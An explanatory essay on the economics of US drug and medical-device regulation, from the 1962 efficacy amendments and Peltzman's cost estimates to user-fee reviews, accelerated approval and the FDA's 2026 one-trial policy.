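Under the 1938 law, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180, the company could start selling the drug. The FDA could not require evidence that the drug worked. Companies could also give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision, as David Seidman explained in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977).

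Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. The complaint, more about money than safety, was that companies were patenting minor variants of existing drugs and selling them at high prices with exaggerated claims. A former medical director of a drug company testified that the industry defended itself by pointing to its research on better medicines and the many failures behind each success. He agreed that failures were common but objected that "they market so many of their failures".

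Kefauver's bill might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had held up the application to sell it in the United States because she thought the testing was inadequate. But the company had already supplied 1,200 American doctors with more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took them, and doctors had no legal duty to tell them the drug was experimental. At least ten babies with deformities were born to American women who had taken the tablets.

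The 1962 amendments made three main changes. A company now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". It needed the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people and had to follow rules for the tests, including one on patients' consent. Congress also ended automatic approval, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it, however long that took.

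In *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Hooper and Henderson (2024) argue that the law had almost nothing to do with the disaster that produced it. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so requiring proof of efficacy would not have stopped it, and the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs. They are right about the efficacy rule, but the law also tightened controls on drug trials, and thalidomide had reached American patients through such trials.

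### From animal tests to approval

The process that grew out of the 1962 law has five main steps.

1. The company tests the compound in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials.
2. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose.
3. In phase 2, they give it to as many as several hundred patients with the disease, to look for signs that it works and for common side effects.
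4. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually assigning treatments at random.
5. The company submits all the evidence, and the FDA decides whether it may sell the drug and what it may claim for it.

The burden on companies grew quickly. The drug maker Parke-Davis sent the FDA 430 pages for a new drug in 1958, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. The FDA's average review time rose from seven months before the law to 27 months by 1967, according to rough figures in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978). The paper also cites estimates that one in three drugs entering human trials in the 1950s reached the market, compared with fewer than one in ten later. The higher failure rate does not necessarily mean that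 regulation did harm, because good trials should eliminate drugs that don't work.

Seidman quotes an American Medical Association spokesman who argued that keeping a valuable drug off the market during long trials could cause more deaths than exact knowledge of its side effects would prevent. This is the objection about wrongful delay. Peltzman tried to weigh such losses against the law's benefits, although he measured them in dollars.

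### Peltzman's estimate

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single active compound that nobody had marketed before. The count leaves out new combinations and copies of existing drugs but includes almost all important breakthroughs.

| Average launches per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
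| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

The average for new chemical entities fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70, a drop of 61%. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman built a model in which companies try to close the gap between the number of drugs they want on the market and the number already there:

launches in a year = k × (drugs wanted − drugs already available)

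The number of drugs companies want to have on the market depends on how many prescriptions pharmacies had been filling and how much people had been spending on doctors. Peltzman used figures from about two years earlier, since a drug then took about two years to develop. He estimated from 15 annual observations, from 1948 to 1962, that k was about 0.67, so if companies wanted 60 more drugs than were available, they would launch about 40 that year.

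Given the actual figures for prescriptions and spending after 1962, the model predicted 41 drug launches a year. Companies launched about 16, and Peltzman attributed the shortfall of 25 to the law.

He then valued the missing drugs by consumer surplus, the amount that buyers would have paid for a drug beyond its actual price. He estimated that the drugs launched in a typical year gave buyers a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million a year after it. Buyers would lose the $42 million difference every year from then on. At a 10% discount rate, the present value of those losses is $420 million for each year's missing drugs.

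Peltzman weighed this against the money that the law saved people from wasting on useless drugs. He reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they would have abandoned the new drugs as they gained experience. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had the same share of prescriptions in their categories, 8.3%, after four years as after one. He therefore concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. He put the law's net cost at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases, after allowing for a higher estimate of waste based on expert opinion and for weaker price competition. Americans were spending about $5 billion a year on prescription drugs, so his estimate came to between $250 million and $500 million a year.

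That figure leaves out the law's effects on drug safety. Peltzman covered safety in a longer study, where he compared the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances. His conclusion was again unfavorable to the law. Seidman called that analysis "necessarily highly speculative", because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented.

The omission could change the answer. A loss of $250 million to $500 million a year adds up to between $2.5 billion and $5 billion over a decade. If the law prevented one disaster per decade that would have injured 10,000 babies, the benefit would cover that loss as long as preventing each injury was worth $250,000 to $500,000 in 1970 money. If it prevented no such disaster, Peltzman's estimate would not need correcting for the omission.

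### A fall that began before the law

Launches had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress passed the amendments. Measured from 27, the fall to the later average of 16 is about 40% instead of 61%.

Peltzman answered that his model explained nearly all of the earlier drop. In the model, a burst of launches fills the gap between the drugs companies want and those they have, so fewer launches follow until demand grows. It predicted that launches would recover to more than 40 a year for most of the 1960s. But he estimated the model on 15 years that included the drop, so its fit to the drop is weak evidence that it could forecast the next eight years. His second model, based on differences among 42 categories of drugs, also predicted no fall after 1962, but it explained only 14% of the variation in launches among the categories.

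A more serious weakness is that the main model includes only demand. If drugs became harder to discover after 1962, or companies became more cautious, the model would blame the law for the result. Grabowski and colleagues discussed three such explanations:

- Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries during the 1940s and 1950s, when they found many antibiotics, tranquillisers and drugs for high blood pressure. The head of the FDA favoured this explanation and pointed out that approvals had also fallen in England, France and Germany.
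- Thalidomide may have made doctors less willing to prescribe new drugs and companies less willing to risk their reputations on them. The economist Stanley Lebergott said this would have reduced launches even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years".
- Advances in safety testing may have raised costs, since companies would have adopted many of the new tests anyway to avoid lawsuits.

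The thalidomide explanation is especially hard to separate from the law, because the disaster led to both the new rules and the new caution at about the same time.

Data from one country do not settle the question, even when the model accounts for the supply of discoveries. Martin Baily, another economist, applied such a model to American data up to 1969 and found that both regulation and the exhaustion of easy discoveries had reduced the number of new drugs per research dollar. When Grabowski and colleagues extended his data to 1974, the effect of exhaustion almost vanished, but the effect of regulation remained.

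### Britain as a control group

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to estimate what would have happened in the United States without the 1962 law, because British companies drew on the same science as American ones and thalidomide had harmed British families. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. For each country, the researchers divided the number of new drugs that its laboratories discovered and its companies launched there by research spending about five years earlier.

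| Period | US drugs per $1 million of research | British drugs per $1 million of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen threefold anyway, the law accounts for the remaining factor of two. More detailed calculations gave a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, and the three economists concluded that the law had probably at least doubled the cost of a new drug. They attributed a little over a third of the total increase in cost to the law.

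The comparison could understate or overstate the law's effect. British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the American law probably raised their costs too, which would make the estimate too low. The British figures include only two years before the law, too few to show whether the two countries had been following the same trend. The detailed calculations also treated all of 1962 as a year under the new rules, although the law passed only that October, so they may count part of the earlier fall as an effect of the law.

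Events after 1971 give the estimate some support. Once Britain also required proof of efficacy, its number of drugs per research dollar fell by more than half, while the American number fell by about a quarter. But American companies were moving research abroad in those years, so the two countries were no longer as separate as the comparison requires.

Counts of launches also suggest a large effect. Peltzman reported that American companies launched 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If American launches had kept pace with British ones, there would have been more than twice as many in the later period. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) reports that a later study by Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, estimated that regulation had reduced launches by 60%. Together, the studies make it likely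 that the law caused a large part of the fall, but they don't support Peltzman's claim that it caused all of it.

### Were the missing drugs any good?

At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA said that the number of "truly important" new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. If so, the law had kept out only drugs that patients could do without. According to Seidman, Peltzman replied that the FDA's criteria were highly subjective and that an unpublished version of the agency's list showed a significant change.

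Sales figures give the FDA a little support. Between 1957–61 and 1967–71, the number of new chemical entities fell by 67%, but their total sales fell by only 40%, according to data in Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977). The missing drugs therefore seem to have been smaller sellers on average. But the whole drug market was growing, and new drugs' share of it fell from 20% to 5.5%. That drop would be surprising if the only drugs companies had stopped launching were trivial ones.

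Sales may be a poor guide to quality in any case. Peltzman assumed that doctors would learn within four years whether a drug worked, but a doctor who sees a patient recover usually can't tell whether the drug was responsible. Seidman argued that doctors learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. Steady sales could therefore mean that doctors kept making the same mistake. Gieringer, a critic of the FDA, noted that worthless patent medicines had often been extremely profitable.

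Peltzman anticipated part of this objection and checked his results against the choices of three groups of experts.

Hospitals often buy drugs on the advice of specialist committees. One year after launch, new drugs from 1960–62 had 5.6% of sales in their categories inside hospitals and 14.0% outside. After four years, the hospital share had risen to 11.8%, close to the 13.6% outside. Because the gap nearly closed, the committees seem to have been slow to adopt the new drugs rather than better at rejecting bad ones.

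California and Illinois had lists of drugs that their public assistance programmes would pay for. California listed 43% of the drugs launched in 1946–62 and 29% of those launched in 1964–70, while Illinois listed 31% and 27%. If the law had improved the quality of new drugs, these shares should have risen. The later shares may be lower partly because officials were slow to add the newest drugs, but excluding the most recent launches made little difference.

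The American Medical Association's evaluations reflected better on the law. Using them, Peltzman classified 16 of 80 drugs launched in 1960–62 as possibly ineffective or no better than cheaper alternatives, compared with nine of 94 in 1964–70. The share of drugs without such doubts therefore rose from 80% to 90%. If those shares applied to all new chemical entities before and after the law, the number of good drugs fell from about 33 a year to about 15, a drop of 56%. This is only slightly less than the 61% drop in all launches.

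On this evidence, the law improved the average quality of new drugs, but most of the missing drugs would probably have worked. The improvement in the medical association's ratings was larger than chance would usually produce, so Peltzman went too far in thinking that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same results.

Peltzman's tests also leave out the products that the efficacy rule may have affected most. About 80% of the "other new drugs" were combinations of existing compounds, which the medical association strongly criticized. Launches of other new drugs fell from 298 a year to 94. Peltzman assumed that these drugs had no net value, so he did not count the decline as a loss, but he also did not fully count any money that patients saved by not buying them.

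The 1962 law also led the FDA to have the National Academy of Sciences review whether older drugs worked. The review was unfinished when Peltzman wrote, and the FDA later removed many products from the market because of it. The removals suggest that useless products had been more common than his sales figures implied. But the review covered combinations and copies as well as new compounds, so it does not show that the new compounds missing after 1962 would have been useless.

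Hooper and Henderson still infer from this research that Americans may have "about 60 percent fewer good new drugs". To reach that figure, they must assume that the law caused the entire fall and removed good and bad drugs in equal proportion. They also blame the law for the rise in the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug, from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s. But the efficacy rule was already in force in the 1970s, so it can explain the later increase only if regulators kept demanding more evidence under it.

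### The drug lag

Some drugs reached American patients years late. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs that became available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. He found that the United States was well behind, which he called the "drug lag". Senator Gaylord Nelson had hurt Peltzman's case at the 1973 hearings by repeatedly challenging him to name one significant drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, replied that his estimate also covered drugs that nobody had developed because of the law. Wardell could answer the objection by discussing actual drugs and their medical value, and he concluded that the United States had "lost more than it has gained" by being more cautious than Britain.

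The heart drugs practolol and oxprenolol show how difficult the judgment was. Both were sold in Britain but not in the United States, where doctors could prescribe a related drug, propranolol. Nelson and the FDA considered propranolol an adequate substitute, but some patients with asthma or heart failure could not tolerate it and might have done better on one of the British drugs. In the mid-1970s, however, practolol's maker withdrew it from general use after it damaged some patients' eyes. The American delay on practolol therefore prevented harm as well as withholding a benefit.

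At least some of the lag came from how the FDA worked rather than from the law itself. FDA staff told Seidman that one official who could block heart drugs had been suspicious of anything a company said, and the agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. By 1974 the FDA had retracted its claim that Americans were missing nothing, and Wardell said its performance had improved markedly. Later reforms shortened reviews without repealing the efficacy rule.

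The FDA's incentives also favoured delay. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said the agency could not find any congressional hearing that had investigated its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals had been too frequent to count.

American companies responded by launching new drugs abroad first. Grabowski and Vernon traced drugs discovered by American laboratories and launched in Britain. Two-thirds of those launched there in 1960–62 had already gone on sale in the United States. Of those launched in 1972–74, nearly two-thirds reached the United States later or had not reached it at all.

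Selling abroad was easier for large multinational companies, and the same study found that innovation became more concentrated. The number of companies launching at least one new chemical entity fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71. Part of that decline was unavoidable because there were far fewer new drugs. Better evidence is that the four largest companies' share of new-drug sales rose from 24% to 49%, while their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26%. The drug record supports the claim that premarket approval favours large firms, although the four companies' share of new-drug sales hardly changed until several years after the law passed.

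### Does approval create trust?

Approval could also increase innovation by giving people a reason to trust new products. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and others have developed this argument for goods whose quality buyers cannot judge for themselves.

Suppose a drug that works is worth $100 to a patient, a useless one is worth nothing, and half of all new drugs are useless. Patients who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50. A company that needs $60 to supply a working drug will stay out of the market, while a company selling useless pills that cost $5 to supply can make a profit. If approval keeps out the useless drugs and adds $20 to the cost of the working one, patients will pay up to $100, and the company with the working drug can cover its $80 cost.

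The result depends on what share of drugs were useless before the rule. If only one in ten had been useless, patients would have paid up to $90, and the honest company could have sold its drug without approval. The rule would then have added $20 to the company's costs while raising what patients would pay by only $10.

Peltzman raised this possibility himself in a footnote, suggesting that the law might provide a certificate of quality that private firms could not profitably supply. A private tester that sold its findings to patients would struggle to stop others from using them for free, and one paid by drug companies would have trouble persuading patients that it was impartial. If many drugs had been ineffective before 1962, official approval could have raised demand by more than it raised costs, and companies would have launched more new drugs.

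Companies launched fewer new drugs after the law, so any gain in trust was too small to outweigh the other pressures on launches. Sales of individual drugs also show little sign of a gain. Each important new drug accounted for about 0.1% of all prescriptions both before and after the law. Peltzman also found that sales of older drugs did not grow faster after 1962, once he allowed for competition from new ones.

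These tests are limited because thalidomide may have reduced demand for new drugs at the same time as approval increased it. Peltzman's comparison also cannot measure the value of approval as a whole, because the FDA already reviewed drugs for safety before 1962. At most, it measures how much trust the efficacy rule and the other amendments added in their first eight years.

A 2016 reply to Peltzman, *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, applies the trust argument to the trials themselves. Good trials are expensive, and a doctor may be unable to tell a good one from a bad one. If no regulator checks the trials, companies that run cheap, weak ones can undercut those that run careful ones. The paper also accepts that a regulator can demand too much and raise the cost of research. The trust argument therefore supports having some minimum standard of evidence, but it does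 not show that Congress or the FDA chose the right one after 1962.

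## How drug review was made faster after 1962

The 1962 law still requires drug companies to prove that a new drug works, but the FDA now decides much sooner than it did in the 1980s. Congress gave the agency money for more reviewers and held it to deadlines, and the agency began to accept earlier signs of benefit for serious diseases. Much of the delay that critics had blamed on premarket approval therefore came from how the FDA was staffed and instructed.

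### AIDS and accelerated approval

In the 1980s most people who developed AIDS died within a few years, sooner than a new drug could pass through ordinary trials and review. On 11 October 1988 about a thousand protesters, many from the activist group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland and demanded access to experimental drugs. Unlike most victims of wrongful delay, people with AIDS knew which drugs they were waiting for and could tell reporters.

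The FDA could already move quickly when it wanted to. In March 1987 it approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, less than four months after the maker applied. Most of the remaining wait was for trials, which had to run until researchers could see whether patients lived longer.

In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company win approval with evidence from a "surrogate endpoint", as BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains. A surrogate is a measurement that should predict whether patients will benefit. For AIDS drugs it was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, because that count can change within months. The company may start selling the drug on that evidence but must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails.

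Accelerated approval reduces wrongful delay at the risk of more wrongful approvals. One was Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, approved this way in February 2011. In a trial of 463 women, 36% of those who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on a placebo. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, found no benefit. The drug stayed on sale for 12 years, until the FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023. Confirmatory trials protect patients only if they finish promptly and the regulator acts on the results.

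### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992 to speed up reviews. Companies paid a fee when they applied for approval, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and committed to deadlines. By 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs, and the agency promised to decide 90% of applications within ten months, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The FDA could meet a deadline by either approving or rejecting the drug.

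Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, attributed about two-thirds of that fall, or six to seven months, to the acts. Most of the acts' effect came in the first five years.

The economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues used approval dates, withdrawal dates and sales to estimate how much patients and companies gained from having drugs on sale those months earlier, and how much harm the less safe drugs might have done. They put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. With the lowest gain and the highest cost, the public was still $1.4 billion better off.

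NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that dangerous drugs may have caused the loss of up to 56,000 years of life. But the researchers identified dangerous drugs by their withdrawal from the market, so the estimate could miss harm from drugs that stayed on sale. They also combined all types of drug, although faster review may have been worth much more for cancer drugs, say, than for another painkiller.

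In 2012, Congress extended user fees to generic drugs, the cheaper copies that other companies sell once a patent expires. In *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), the economist Casey Mulligan found that after Congress renewed those fees in 2017 and barriers to entry came down, more generic makers entered the market and prices fell. He also estimated that easier entry discouraged innovation, because companies that develop new drugs earn less when copies arrive sooner, but that the benefit of lower prices outweighed this loss. Relaxing a rule can therefore help consumers while reducing innovation.

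### Were drugs approved near the deadline less safe?

A reviewer who is running out of time may approve a drug without settling every doubt. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues tested this in 2008. They compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and counted how many in each group later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind.

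The FDA found errors in the study, and Carpenter published corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15%, or about 13, later had one of these serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. At the 5% rate, four or five of the 88 would have had one. According to *News briefs* in a clinical newsletter, the drugs approved near deadlines included the painkiller Vioxx and the diabetes drug Rezulin. Their makers withdrew Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks and Rezulin because it damaged some patients' livers.

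With so few drugs involved, a handful of classification errors could change the result considerably. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA said it could not reproduce the original numbers, and one of its officials objected that it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Only 28% of drugs in Carpenter's data fell into that group, so the two sides were evidently counting differently. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli criticised a follow-up study by Carpenter for further data errors and for omitting other factors that could explain the pattern. For example, a drug with worrying trial results might both take longer to review and cause more harm later.

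*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (*Health Affairs*, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after the fee law. The rate of new black box warnings and safety withdrawals rose from 21.2 to 26.7 per 100 drugs. This comparison has no control group, and the FDA may simply have become more willing to issue warnings. Together the studies make it plausible that deadlines caused some harm, but none of them shows that the harm outweighed the benefit of faster review. If rushed decisions are the problem, the FDA could reduce them by hiring more reviewers, without returning to two-year reviews.

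### How long trials steer research

The user-fee law shortened the FDA's review but left the trials that precede it largely unchanged. If a drug candidate takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, as Amodei says, abolishing a ten-month review would save only about a tenth of that time.

The length of trials can also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied cancer drugs, which companies usually have to show help patients live longer. Showing this takes longer when patients have a better outlook. They cite two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company paid for a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body. The National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients whose cancer had not spread.

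They then counted the trials open to each group of patients between 1973 and 2011.

| Stage of cancer | Clinical trials |
|---|---|
| Recurrent (returned after treatment) | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (spread to distant parts of the body) | 11,923 |
| Regional (spread nearby) | 10,404 |
| Localised (not spread) | 6,083 |
| In situ (earliest stage) | 152 |
| Prevention | 523 |

About 70% of patients with localised cancer survive for five years, compared with 10% of those with metastatic cancer, yet companies and public funders ran only half as many trials for patients with localised cancer.

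The economists also tested whether early cancers attract less research because they offer fewer promising ideas. They looked at cancers for which the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints, which let a trial end without waiting to measure how long patients survive. In those cancers, research did not decline as survival improved. They also found that long trials deterred private funders more than public ones. All six drugs that the FDA had approved for preventing cancer had relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

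Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of these long waits, a loss of $89 billion if each year of life is valued at $100,000. Their estimate is some of the best evidence that a testing requirement can prevent useful products from existing.

The FDA is at most partly to blame for the loss, however. Patents last 20 years and companies usually file for them before trials begin, so an 18-year trial leaves almost no time to sell the drug without competition. Starting the patent term when the drug goes on sale would reduce that problem without weakening the evidence. The economists could not say how much of the effect came from patents and how much from companies' impatience for profits. Wider use of surrogates would shorten the wait, but it would save lives only if the surrogates predicted survival.

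### What a new drug costs

Critics of the FDA often cite an estimate of $2.56 billion per approved drug, which comes from *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, 2016). DiMasi works at a Tufts University centre that drug companies partly fund. Ten companies gave the researchers confidential spending figures for 106 drugs, and outsiders cannot check those figures.

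Of the $2.56 billion per approved drug, companies actually spent about $1.4 billion, including what they spent on drugs that failed. The other $1.16 billion is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, at 10.5% a year, which is reasonable for an investor to count. At that rate, $100 million spent eight years before approval counts as $222 million.

Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public company accounts instead and estimated a median cost of about $1 billion, which also includes failures and the cost of waiting. They found figures for only 63 of the 355 drugs approved from 2009 to 2018, and many of those drugs came from smaller companies. A median is also less sensitive to a few very expensive drugs than DiMasi's average.

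Neither total measures the cost of regulation, because companies would need laboratories and some trials even if no law required them. Doctors and insurers also want evidence that a drug works. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the 1962 law caused a little over a third of the rise in costs in the 1960s, but the share may be quite different now.

The cost of a single requirement is easier to estimate. FDA leaders put the cost of one pivotal trial, a large late-stage trial meant to support approval, at $30 million to $150 million, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. A second required trial would therefore make up roughly 1% to 6% of DiMasi's total. The true share could be higher, because companies also run such trials on drugs that fail, and a second trial can delay sales unless it runs alongside the first.

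### The vaccines of 2020

Pfizer and BioNTech asked the FDA to authorise their COVID-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the agency did so 21 days later. It used an emergency power that lets it act on less evidence than full approval requires, though the companies had tested the vaccine in a trial of about 44,000 people. The FDA granted full approval in August 2021. Companies had saved time before the review by overlapping the phases of their trials and making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Large advance orders from governments reduced the financial risk.

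Mulligan concluded that this faster approval had "unprecedented net benefits", because the vaccines helped the whole economy as well as the people who received them. He also counted the harm from unproven remedies that people used while they waited. But he thought the process was still too slow. A delay of half a year cost the United States about a trillion dollars, according to a summary of his work by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

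That is about $5.5 billion a day, or $115 billion for the 21-day review. Skipping the review would probably have saved less than that, since companies had few doses ready in December 2020. The estimate also assumes that the vaccines worked, which nobody knew until the trial results came out in November. In March 2020 the FDA had used the same emergency power to authorise hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. It revoked the authorisation in June, after trial evidence suggested that the drug did not help.

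### One trial or two

The FDA traditionally read the 1962 law as requiring two successful trials. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and his colleague Vinay Prasad announced in a medical journal that one trial plus supporting evidence, such as laboratory findings about how the drug works, would normally be enough. They argued that the quality of trials matters more than their number, and that lower costs would encourage companies to develop more drugs.

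The reason to require a second trial is that a useless drug can pass one by chance. Under the usual statistical standard, about 25 of every 1,000 useless drugs would appear to work in one trial, but fewer than one would pass two. A second trial also rejects some drugs that work. If each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time, 90 of every 100 good drugs would pass one trial and 81 would pass both.

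Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, said he had worked on drugs that "had a great first study and didn't fare as well on the second", according to BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026). The same happened with Makena, which the FDA approved after one successful trial. Deva Puranam, an industry adviser, warned that the policy would let companies mistake unusual results for breakthroughs. He suggested accepting one trial if it was larger and more rigorous, or enforcing companies' duty to run further trials after approval.

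The change was smaller in practice than it sounded. Congress had explicitly allowed approval on one trial with supporting evidence since 1997, and 66% of the new drugs approved in 2024 had relied on a single trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 onwards approvals were most often based on one study. He acknowledged that this might give patients earlier access but worried about the strength of the evidence.

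Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official who now works for a company that runs trials, doubted that the announcement would increase innovation. She said that companies needed "regulatory certainty" and that the agency kept reversing advice it had given them. In February, for instance, the FDA refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine because of a trial design that the company said the agency had agreed to, then reversed its decision a week later.

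Makary left the FDA in May, and Prasad also left. The agency's revised draft guidance, published that summer, treats one trial with supporting evidence as a routine option but not the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). A company planning a multi-year trial therefore had to follow three versions of the policy in one year, although the law had not changed.

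### Faster reviews with fewer staff

Makary also tried to speed up the review itself. In mid-2025 the FDA began offering "national priority" vouchers, which promised decisions on selected drugs within one to two months. RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, had welcomed his one-trial policy, but the vouchers drew sharper criticism from within the profession. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new-drugs office, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, RAPS's report from an industry conference.

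By November 2026 the agency had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers. That month Reuters reported that the agency had quietly stopped advancing new applications, though the FDA said work on the programme was continuing, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. Approvals within months show that the FDA can concentrate its staff on a few drugs, but not that it could do the same for every application. It is too early to know whether the faster reviews missed safety problems.

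Meanwhile, the government was cutting the workforce that user fees had built up. The FDA lost about 3,500 employees in 2025, which delayed some applications, according to BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026). Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026. It still met nearly all its user-fee deadlines for novel products in 2025, according to Silverman and Pham's *It's About Time* (2026). Meeting deadlines is only a partial test of staffing, since an agency can also meet them by examining applications less carefully or rejecting more of them.

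In October 2026 the FDA announced another plan, this time to review rare disease drugs. One analyst hoped it would leave investors with less of a "guessing game" (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). By December the agency had its second acting commissioner since Makary left (Tobacco Reporter, 2026, *Sara Brenner Named Acting FDA Commissioner*).

### Why new drugs do not show that the rules are free

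The FDA approved 56 novel therapies in 2025, down from 59 in 2024, by BioSpace's count. BioSpace's *Cancer, rare disease dominate FDA approvals in H1 2026* (2026) reports 26 approvals in the first half of 2026, seven more than in the same period of 2025. Counts vary depending on whether they include products such as vaccines and gene therapies, which a separate part of the agency reviews.

Even allowing for differences in what people count, the industry is clearly still producing new drugs at a rate comparable to that of the 1950s. Premarket approval therefore does not end innovation, but the rate is weak evidence of how much innovation the rules prevent, because companies have far more scientific knowledge and money than they had then. If research spending quadruples while a rule doubles the cost of each drug, approvals will double, but without the rule they would have quadrupled.

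For the same reason, the increase in early 2026 does not show that the staff cuts were harmless. Companies had begun developing those drugs years before the cuts. If the upheaval at the FDA has led investors to abandon early research, the resulting drop in approvals will not appear until the 2030s.

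## What happened when medical device rules were relaxed

Medical devices allow a better test of regulation's effects than drugs do, because every new drug needs premarket approval, which leaves no exempt drugs for comparison. The FDA sorts devices into classes with very different rules. Since 1980 it has moved some types of device to a class with lighter rules and left similar types where they were, and those can serve as a control group.

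### The three classes

Congress extended the FDA's authority over devices in 1976. The agency assigns each type of device to a class based on its risk. The economist Parker Rogers describes the usual requirements for each class in *Regulating the Innovators* (2025).

| Class | Example | What the maker must usually do before selling | Share of device types |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, low risk | Tongue depressors | Register its facility | 41% |
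| II, moderate risk | Daily-wear soft contact lenses | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market | 56% |
| III, high risk | Extended-wear soft contact lenses | Win premarket approval with clinical evidence | 2% |

The class II procedure, known as 510(k), rarely involves a clinical trial. A maker that can't show equivalence to an older device has to seek full approval. A markedly new kind of device starts in class III because nobody yet knows its risks, although since 1997 its maker has been able to ask for a lower class.

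### What the reviews cost

*FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), a survey of 204 companies, is the usual source for cost figures. It found that bringing a class III device from concept to approval cost an average of $94 million, including $75 million for stages linked to the FDA. A 510(k) device cost an average of $31 million, including $24 million for such stages.

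The companies said full approval took 54 months from their first contact with the FDA, compared with 11 months in Europe. A 510(k) review took ten months from the first filing. Companies that had first discussed a clinical study with the FDA waited 31 months from that discussion.

These numbers probably overstate the burden. The companies, most of them young, reported their own costs, and trade associations for device makers and venture capitalists supported the survey. Only about 20% of the companies contacted replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. An FDA spokesman also said the survey "compared apples to oranges", because companies approach the FDA earlier in a device's development than they approach European regulators (FDAnews, *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation*, 2010).

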